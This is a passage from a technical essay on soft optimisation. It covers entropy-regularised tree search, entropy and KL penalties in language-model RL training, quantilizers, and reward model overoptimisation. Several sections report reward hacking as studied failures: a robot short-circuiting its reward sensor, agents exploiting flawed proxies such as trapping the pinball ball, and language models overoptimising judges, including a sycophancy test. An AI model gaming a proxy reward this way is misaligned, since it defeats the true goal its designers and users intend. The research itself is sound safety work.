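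UCT recommended going left for a reward of 0.9, because the first trials to the right looked worse. On such chains, it can need an astronomical number of trials to correct this mistake. MENTS at a temperature of 1 quickly found the final reward, because the entropy bonus kept it exploring to the right.

Painter and colleagues then lowered the final reward to 0.5. The best plan is now to go left immediately for 0.9, but at the same temperature the softened value of going right is 2.74:

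log(exp(0.5) + exp(0) + exp(0.1) + … + exp(0.8)) ≈ 2.74.

The log-sum-exp combines ten possible endings to the right. None is worth more than 0.8, but because there are ten of them, the softened value is above 0.9. A longer search only brings the planner's estimate closer to 2.74, so it still recommends going right. If the planner follows the same rule at every state, it continues to the end and earns 0.5.

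A lower temperature would fix this. From the same formula, MENTS makes the right first choice in the modified chain once its temperature is below about 0.14. Painter and colleagues prove a general guarantee when the temperature is at most

Δ / (3H log|A|),

where Δ is the smallest nonzero difference between the optimal values of two actions in any state. Here that is about 0.005. But a low temperature made MENTS explore too little on the original chain, where the final reward was 1. Two tasks that differ in a single reward can therefore need very different temperatures, and the planner doesn't know in advance which one it faces.

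### Separating exploration from the recommendation

Painter and colleagues propose two repairs. Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS) still samples actions softly, but it estimates their plain values, using the maximum instead of the log-sum-exp, and recommends the action with the highest plain value. Decaying Entropy Tree Search (DENTS) does the same and also keeps a separate record of the entropy available after each action. It works as follows:

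1. While searching, DENTS adds a weighted entropy bonus to each action's plain value and samples from the resulting exponential probabilities.
2. The weight on the bonus falls as the planner visits a state more often, so early trials explore widely and later ones concentrate on reward.
3. After the search, DENTS ignores the entropy record and recommends the action with the highest plain value.

On the modified chain, the entropy bonus may send many early trials to the right. The value estimates without the bonus converge to 0.9 for going left and 0.8 for going right, so DENTS eventually recommends going left.

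Painter and colleagues prove that expected simple regret falls exponentially with the number of trials for both methods, at any search temperature. For DENTS, the proof covers any entropy weight that stays within a fixed limit, even one that never decays. Every action always has some probability of being tried, so the plain values eventually become accurate. These separate values guarantee the right recommendation, while the decaying weight directs more of a limited search towards reward.

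### Grid, sailing and Go results

Painter and colleagues tested the planners on two grid tasks, with 25 runs of each planner. They chose each planner's settings by a separate search. Every 250 trials, they estimated the quality of each planner's recommendations from 250 simulated attempts.

In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-12 grid, the agent earns a reward only if it reaches a goal without falling into a hole. UCT and BTS have no useful values until a trial happens to reach the goal. Entropy gives MENTS and DENTS some guidance before then, because an agent in a hole has no further choices and gets no entropy bonus. DENTS performed about as well as MENTS, and BTS improved more over time than UCT.

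In the Sailing Problem, played on a 6-by-6 grid, every step carries a penalty that depends on the changing wind. The planner therefore gets immediate feedback on its choices and has less need for an exploration bonus. UCT did well, BTS and DENTS performed about as well, and entropy seemed to hinder MENTS slightly.

In the Go tournament, each pair of planners played 100 games, with five seconds per move. All the planners used the same neural networks from KataGo, an open-source Go program. The baseline was PUCT, a version of UCT that uses a network's suggested moves. BTS and DENTS each won 57 or 58 games against PUCT. Equally strong players would often produce one such result by chance, though two are somewhat less likely.

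BTS also ran faster than PUCT, completing about 5,400 trials per move compared with about 1,050, partly because it can store its action probabilities in a table and sample from it quickly. Soft search might therefore win because it runs more trials, even if each trial is no more useful.

The matches between the soft planners are more informative about the objective. BTS beat MENTS in 75 of 100 games, although both sampled their actions softly and ran roughly 5,000 trials per move. DENTS beat MENTS in 74 games but drew 50–50 with BTS, so a decaying entropy bonus gave no measurable advantage over none. Painter and colleagues suggest that the neural networks already guided the search much better than entropy could.

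The Go versions of these planners also used average returns instead of the maximum value, because taking the maximum passed on errors from the networks. The tournament therefore doesn't directly test the planners in the convergence proof.

### Entropy and score in language-model training

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. In reinforcement learning on maths or coding problems, a program usually checks the answer and gives the reward. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to each question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

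Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus or a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Entropy fell quickly while test scores rose. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score. After 800 steps, both figures had passed 90%.

They found that the relation between test score R and average entropy H fitted the curve

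R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. At zero entropy the score reaches its predicted ceiling, b − a. If entropy starts at 1 and falls to 0.1, the model has already made about 94% of the gain that the curve predicts, whatever the values of a and b. For models in the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

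The curve follows models during training, so its high-entropy points come from less-trained models. Learning more about the problems may both raise a model's score and lower its entropy. The curve therefore doesn't measure how much performance is lost to softness.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a covariance. Under natural policy gradient, the change in entropy in one step is approximately

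−(learning rate) × covariance(log π(a|s), A(s, a)).

For example, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only one leads to a reward of 1. The covariance is about 0.20 if the more likely token is right, so the update lowers entropy, and about −0.20 if the less likely token is right, so the update raises it. A model that is usually right when it is confident will therefore become even more certain. In the experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

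Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to the same training method tests softness more directly. Cui and colleagues found that entropy bonuses with weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve scores over the baselines. A KL penalty for diverging from the original model also stabilised entropy but lowered scores.

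Restricting only the few tokens with the largest covariances worked better. Clip-Cov leaves a small number of these tokens out of each update. KL-Cov penalises how far their probabilities have moved since the model generated its latest answers, and it affects only 0.2% of tokens in the smaller model and 0.02% in the larger one. The comparison also includes clip-higher, an existing method that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

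| Training method | Average score, 7 billion parameters | Average score, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These are averages over seven maths benchmarks, without error bars. KL-Cov scored higher than ordinary GRPO and kept entropy more than ten times as high once GRPO's had levelled off. So a model can keep high entropy and still score well, and the fitted curve doesn't apply to every training method. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, since studies with other models or other kinds of training data have found different ones.

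Other papers disagree about how useful entropy is. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared entropy bonuses with weights of 0.001 and 0.005 in two preliminary runs. The 0.005 bonus prevented entropy collapse better and gave better test scores, but Cui and colleagues found no improvement with the same weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. This was a single run without a matched comparison, so it can't establish that low entropy reduced the score.

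*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that scores can keep rising without a loss of entropy. The correlation between the two depended heavily on the task, and entropy did not reliably predict performance on most benchmarks. More severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well.

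### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

In ablations, training the same model with or without a KL penalty usually makes only a small difference to its score. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested this on three methods: GRPO, a variant called GRPO-O1, and its own method, SA-GRPO. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) tested it on two models that learn to choose between ways of reasoning.

| Model or method | Average with KL | Average without KL | Change when removed |
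|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37 | 53.97 | +0.60 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.64 | 52.82 | +0.18 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.13 | 53.31 | −0.82 |
| Pattern selection, 1.5 billion parameters | — | — | +2.4 |
| Pattern selection, 7 billion parameters | — | — | +1.9 |

In the first three rows, removing the penalty changed the score by less than a point, and not always in the same direction, so they are weak evidence that the penalty consistently lowers scores. Removing it also changed the average answer length, from 572 to 634 tokens for GRPO-O1 and from 602 to 560 for SA-GRPO. The last two rows show a clearer gain, which *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* attributes to the penalty having restricted the model's updates too much.

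*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves out the penalty, citing other work that found its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful. This applies mainly to rewards that a program can check. When the reward may be misleading, the penalty can protect against learning the wrong behaviour.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite result. When models were trained from scratch with GRPO and rewarded only at the end, removing the KL penalty made errors increase during training. But this penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, so, like the moving reference policies discussed earlier, it didn't hold the model near a fixed starting point.

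Even with a fixed reference model, the KL penalty in these experiments can be too weak to test how much performance a softened planner loses in the long run. On a set of school maths problems, *Target Policy Optimization* gave the penalty a weight of 0.001. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the penalty covers the whole answer, the penalty cancels the reward only when the KL divergence reaches 1,000. Averaging the divergence over the answer's tokens would make the penalty even weaker.

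By the earlier rule for rare good actions, a softened planner can find a one-in-a-million answer at any temperature below about 0.07. At a temperature of 0.001, the exact softened optimum would lose almost no performance on such a problem. If removing a penalty this weak changes the score by a point or two, the likely causes are the penalty's effect on a training run of limited length and random variation between runs. To measure how much performance a model loses by staying close to the original, researchers would have to use much larger penalty weights and train until the scores stopped changing.

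## Can a softened planner earn more when the reward or the model is wrong?

A softened or bounded planner can earn more true reward than a greedy one if the planner's errors are concentrated in the options it rates most highly. The greedy planner then chooses an overrated option, while the others usually choose something else. Ordinary noise in the reward doesn't have this effect. A softened planner can even do worse than its base policy if it gives a badly overrated action enough probability.

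### How strict should a quantilizer be?

Suppose the base policy has an average hidden loss of k that the planner's utility function leaves out. By Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer's hidden loss is at most k/q, so its guaranteed true value is

V(q) − k/q.

Lowering q raises both the expected utility and the maximum hidden loss. For exponential utilities with mean 1, the guaranteed value is 1 + ln(1/q) − k/q, which is highest when q = k. If k is 0.05, a 0.05-quantilizer is guaranteed about 3.0, while imitating the base policy is guaranteed only 0.95. A 0.01-quantilizer is guaranteed only 0.6, because its hidden loss could be as high as 5.

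For other distributions, the best q makes V(q) − M, the average amount by which the quantilizer's utility exceeds the cut-off, equal to k/q. The guaranteed value is then M, the utility of the cut-off action. The table applies this rule to the distributions used earlier, with k = 0.05.

| Base policy's utilities | Best q | Guaranteed true value | Guaranteed value of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
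| Normal, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 1.26 | −0.05 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Success or failure, p = 0.001 | 1 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

In the last row, imitation has the best guarantee. Lowering q multiplies the success rate and the possible hidden loss by the same factor, so it helps only if k is smaller than p.

A designer rarely knows k exactly, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose utilities are exponential and the true k is 0.05. A designer who believes k is 0.5 sets q = 0.5 and is still guaranteed 1.6. A designer who believes k is 0.005 sets q = 0.005, and the guarantee falls to −3.7.

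These are worst cases. If the hidden loss is unrelated to utility, it averages k for every q, so the greediest planner earns the most.

### Which hidden rewards favour quantilizing?

Carey extends Taylor's result to hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. True performance is the planner's utility plus a hidden reward, and the designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base policy. The best strategy depends on how good or bad a single action's hidden reward can be.

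| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | V(q) − k/q − c(1−q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Greedy choice or imitation | The larger of (best utility − c) and (base average − k) |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Base average − k |

In the first row, hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harms in the base policy's average. With exponential utilities, the best q becomes k + c. If k is 0.05 and c is 0.2, the guarantee falls from 3.0 to about 1.6.

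The second row is less intuitive. Suppose a hidden loss can never exceed 3 in the delivery example, while hidden benefits can be any size. The greedy planner is guaranteed 10 − 3 = 7. The 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed only 8.05 − 3 = 5.05, because all the schedules it keeps might have the maximum loss while the ones it drops have hidden benefits. If the maximum loss is 8 and k is 0.4, the greedy planner's guarantee falls to 2 and the quantilizer's to 0.05, so imitating the dispatchers is best, at 4.39. (Carey's theorem says that no strategy can be guaranteed more than either value, but the proof supports only the weaker statement that none can be guaranteed more than the larger one.)

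If hidden losses and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base policy can be disastrous. A departure makes some action more likely and another less likely. The first action could have a huge hidden loss that is offset in the base policy's average by a huge hidden benefit from the second. A designer therefore needs a reason to believe that large hidden benefits are impossible before relying on a quantilizer's guarantee.

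### Three games with misleading rewards

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy reward encourages the wrong behaviour. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy reward, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those games. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recorded games and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

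| Task | Human games | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

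The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than imitation, but quantilizers with larger q did not do substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the proxy maximiser but not of imitation.

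The theory predicted a different pattern, since it gave the quantilizer a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one game whose hidden reward had an upper limit. The quantilizer had no guarantee in Hopper, but human games with more forward lean also tended to score higher on the true reward, so selecting for lean favored games that did well on it.

The small number of recorded games may explain part of the difference. The best 1% is about 38 games in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network to play from images. Carey also notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

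The range of q is also unclear. The methods description gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results show 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. This matters for anyone repeating the experiment because the one clear success came at q = 0.01. The results show that quantilizing can avoid a badly misleading proxy, but with five random seeds per method and one set of human games for each task, they are weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

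### When some states report false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any state's reward could be wrong in any way, the agent can't learn which states are good, so the paper assumes that at most a share x of the states is corrupt.

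Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays. The bound on its loss takes four steps, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. In the worst case, every corrupt state has an observed reward above δ and a true reward of 0.
2. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all states passes the threshold.
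3. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most x/(1−δ), so the average true reward per step is at least δ(1 − x/(1−δ)).
4. This is highest at δ = 1 − √x, where it equals (1 − √x)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the softened agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. With 4% corrupt, the bound is 0.36. When the fraction of corrupt states, x, is small, the bound is close to 2√x, so making corruption 100 times rarer reduces the bound only tenfold. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost everything, because it may settle in a corrupt state.

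Randomness alone doesn't give this protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and 100 other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax planner, which chooses actions with probabilities exponential in their observed reward, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent picks each state with equal probability and loses only half the possible reward. A quantilizer with a uniform base policy over the 101 actions would do no better than softmax, so the advantage comes from sampling states instead of actions.

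The agent also has to be able to stay in a good state. For tasks where it must keep moving, Everitt and colleagues extend the method by sampling policies that collect their rewards from separate groups of states. The guarantee is usually much weaker for these tasks, and they describe the extended agent as unsuitable for practical use.

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The first five rows show the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row shows the calculated value for an agent that picks one tile at random from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, each equally likely, and stays on it.

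| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilising agents earned far more true reward than the others in nearly every case. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45, because each result depended mostly on which tile the agent picked.

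The results with one goal are puzzling. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agents should select the same tiles and earn the same average. Yet the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 earned far less than 0.45, and the difference is too large to be due to chance over 100 runs. The agent with δ = 0.8, the value the bound recommends for this grid, earned the least. The bound's guarantee of 0.64 doesn't apply here because it requires at least a fifth of the tiles to be worth 0.8 or more. The implemented agents must also have differed in some way from the simple rule.

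### Few recent tests of quantilizers

Published experiments on quantilizers since 2023 are hard to find. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, describes how to build one with deep reinforcement learning but has no results. Kolb would set a threshold for the return and train the planner to sample only those behaviours of the base policy whose return passes the threshold. A standard KL-regularised algorithm could approximate this if the designer smoothly capped the return at the threshold, so that the planner gained almost nothing by exceeding it.

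With this cap, the planner has to track how much reward it has collected, because the value of further reward depends on whether it has passed the threshold. In a random environment, it may also take bad risks to pass the threshold, or avoid good ones. Kolb suggests testing the method on familiar tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, or on small language models.

Most recent experiments instead concern best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised training. Their results bear on quantilizers only indirectly, because these methods select actions differently.

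### True reward can rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimises an imperfect reward harder. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

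The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the true score followed

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. They fitted the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

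For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n does best at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. The true score there is 1.25 above the original model's, but this gain falls to zero at d = 5. A more cautious planner therefore earns more true reward beyond the peak but less before it.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave better true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on where the true score peaked. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

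Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves the true score at a given KL divergence. It raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the true score. The penalty made the true score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. In this experiment, the benefit came from staying closer to the original model, which early stopping can also do.

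*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic fit.

But optimising a proxy harder doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tests on randomly generated decision processes, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest it never fell, so a softened planner would have had nothing to gain. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the tasks, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens with real rewards.

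### Why noise alone doesn't justify softening

If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the greedy planner still earns the most true reward on average. Suppose the true reward and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain on the proxy is then true reward and half is noise. A 0.1-quantilizer gains 2.48 on the proxy and 1.24 on the true reward. A greedy planner choosing from a million plans gains about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the true reward, so it earns more than the quantilizer even though it overestimates its plan by more.

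Gao and colleagues use this model to interpret their results. In the model, the true score always rises with the proxy score, so the fall in true score they observed must have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution or a tendency for high-scoring answers to exploit the proxy's weaknesses.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the proxy reward are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when these errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn as much proxy reward as desired with almost no KL divergence from its base policy. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Because the policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time, its true reward may hardly improve.

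The policy raises the total probability of outputs with an error above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. For example, if the base policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and c is 10, the average error rises by about 15 at every threshold in the table.

| Threshold t | Base policy's probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 0.1 | 1.06 |
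| 1,000 | One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed errors, raising the average by 15 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 112.5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same increase with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. The KL-regularised objective therefore has no finite maximum at any temperature.

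A quantilizer avoids the last row of the table because its cap prevents it from making such rare outputs ten trillion times as likely. But heavy tails also limit what it can gain. Kwa and colleagues consider a planner that samples from the base policy until the proxy passes a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the planner's true reward eventually returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because plans that pass a very high threshold do so because of their errors. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the true reward indefinitely.

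They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In one test, the Starling model scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so the search found no way to exploit the reward model for a large gain at a small KL divergence. But it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

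Light tails don't guarantee success either, because real errors are probably not independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also note that designers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by bounding the reward. But a bound may create a new problem if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a trading program with heavy-tailed profits and losses.

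### Rare answers that a judge overrates

A KL-regularised planner can also fail badly when the errors are small and bounded. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model trained on an automated judge's scores. In their simplified example, a good answer has a true reward of 0 and a bad answer has −1. The judge gives good answers a score of 0 and bad answers a score of γ, which is greater than 0. Before this training, the model produces a bad answer with probability ε.

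If γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the judge's average error on the original model's answers is 0.002, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy check. At τ = 0.1, however, the KL-regularised model gives bad answers 96% of the time. Bad answers become the majority when τ falls below 0.145, the same critical temperature as in the example with one good action among a thousand. A 0.1-quantilizer would give a bad answer at most 1% of the time.

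Checking more answers from the original model is an inefficient remedy. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the exact answer labelled. By the paper's formula, with 95% confidence, the trained model would still give bad answers at least 73% of the time at τ = 0.1, even with 71,000 labelled samples from the original model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling answers from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, with extra weight on the answers that model is less likely to give. About 1,500 labels would be enough to find all 100 bad answers with 95% confidence. They report that correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking in clinical note-writing and in a test of sycophancy, while labelling the original model's answers did not. The method assumes the true reward is fairly close to the judge's scores,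 which designers usually can't verify.

### Penalties other than KL

If a proxy is positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, some way of optimising it must improve the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that penalising chi-squared divergence can guarantee such an improvement. This divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the base policy.

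In a single decision, a policy's gain over its base policy on any reward equals the covariance, under the base policy, between that reward and the density ratio of the two policies. With a chi-squared penalty strong enough that no probability reaches zero, the density ratio rises linearly with the proxy reward, so the policy gains true reward whenever the proxy and the true reward have positive covariance under the base policy. With a KL penalty, the ratio rises exponentially, so a few actions with very high proxy values can dominate the covariance.

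In the delivery example where the top schedule is really worth −10, the correlation between estimated and true utility is 0.42 under the dispatchers' policy. The weakest chi-squared penalty that keeps every probability above zero gives an average true utility of 5.09. This is higher than the dispatchers' 4.39 and the 1.20 of the KL-regularised planner at τ = 1, but lower than the 0.2-quantilizer's 6.05. However, a positive correlation alone doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will improve on its base policy.

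For tasks with many decisions, *Correlated Proxies* penalizes how often the planner takes each action in each state over the whole task, instead of its action probabilities within each state. Kosoy's quantilal policies limit a similar quantity. On several tasks with flawed rewards, penalizing these frequencies gave better true reward than penalizing action probabilities every time. Chi-squared divergence also often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

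Recent work on best-of-n sampling suggests that estimating the proxy's reliability directly may help more than general softness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. In tests with up to 512 draws, the method was more robust than chi-squared, Poisson and softmax sampling, and combining it with them was about as stable as using it alone. The tests used one small language model and mainly one reward model.

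*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for the right strength of selection. As selection gets stronger, true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When there is a single peak, a designer can search for it efficiently. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a workshop presentation, reports that a method that used a few reliable labels to tune the weight on each reward model kept improving with more samples and beat ordinary best-of-n. Both approaches need some information about the true reward, which a fixed temperature or q doesn't use.

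### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL-regularised planner does have a worst-case guarantee, but it covers a different set of hidden costs from a quantilizer's. For any hidden cost c(a), the planner's expected cost is at most

τ · KL(π ‖ b) + τ log Σ b(a) exp(c(a)/τ).

The second term depends only on the base policy. If a designer can bound it, maximising expected utility minus the KL penalty also maximises the guaranteed true value. A commenter on the LessWrong post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* says that almost every form of regularisation is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the designer has to ask which worst case is realistic.

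The exponential in this formula makes the guarantee sensitive to large, rare costs. If the designer limits the second term to τ log 2, about 0.69τ, an action that the base policy takes once in a million decisions can have a hidden cost of at most 13.8τ. At τ = 0.1 that is only 1.4, so the limit rules out disastrous costs even for actions this rare. Taylor's limit uses the plain average cost, so a one-in-a-million action with a cost of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to k.

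### When the planner's model of the world is wrong

A wrong model can mislead a planner in the same way as a wrong reward. If the model overestimates a plan's return, the difference acts as a hidden loss, so the break-even calculation still applies to a quantilizer that ranks whole plans. Here k is the average overestimate under the base policy, and a designer can measure it by comparing predicted and actual returns. Underestimates act as hidden benefits, so the guarantee also needs a limit on their size.

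Softening can also help by steering the planner away from routes that need precise control. Suppose ice on the path beside the cliff makes the walker slip off with probability 0.01 per step, but the planner's model doesn't include the ice. The greedy planner takes the cliff path and has an expected cost of 19.1. The KL-regularised planner from the earlier example, at τ = 1, takes the detour 95% of the time and has an expected cost of 14.3. Without ice, the expected costs are 10 for the greedy planner and 13.8 for the KL-regularised planner.

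The softened planner is therefore better on average only if the chance of ice is above about 44%. A greedy planner that used the correct probability of ice would switch to the detour at the same threshold, and would do better than the softened planner both above and below it. So softening is most useful when the designer suspects that the model is wrong but can't say how likely the error is.

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved a general result of this kind in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They show that when an adversary can change the rewards or the transition probabilities within certain limits, entropy-regularised learning maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return. For changed transitions, the learner has to use a modified reward, based on the logarithm of the original reward plus a bonus for uncertain next states, so the result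 doesn't mean that adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary reward protects against every change in the environment. They also don't claim that this is the best available method for robustness.

In the cliff example, softening fails if the unexpected change makes the detour 20 steps longer. The greedy planner's cost stays at 10, while the softened planner's rises to 32.8. Softening protects against errors that make precise plans worse than expected, but it hurts when the easy alternative is worse than expected.
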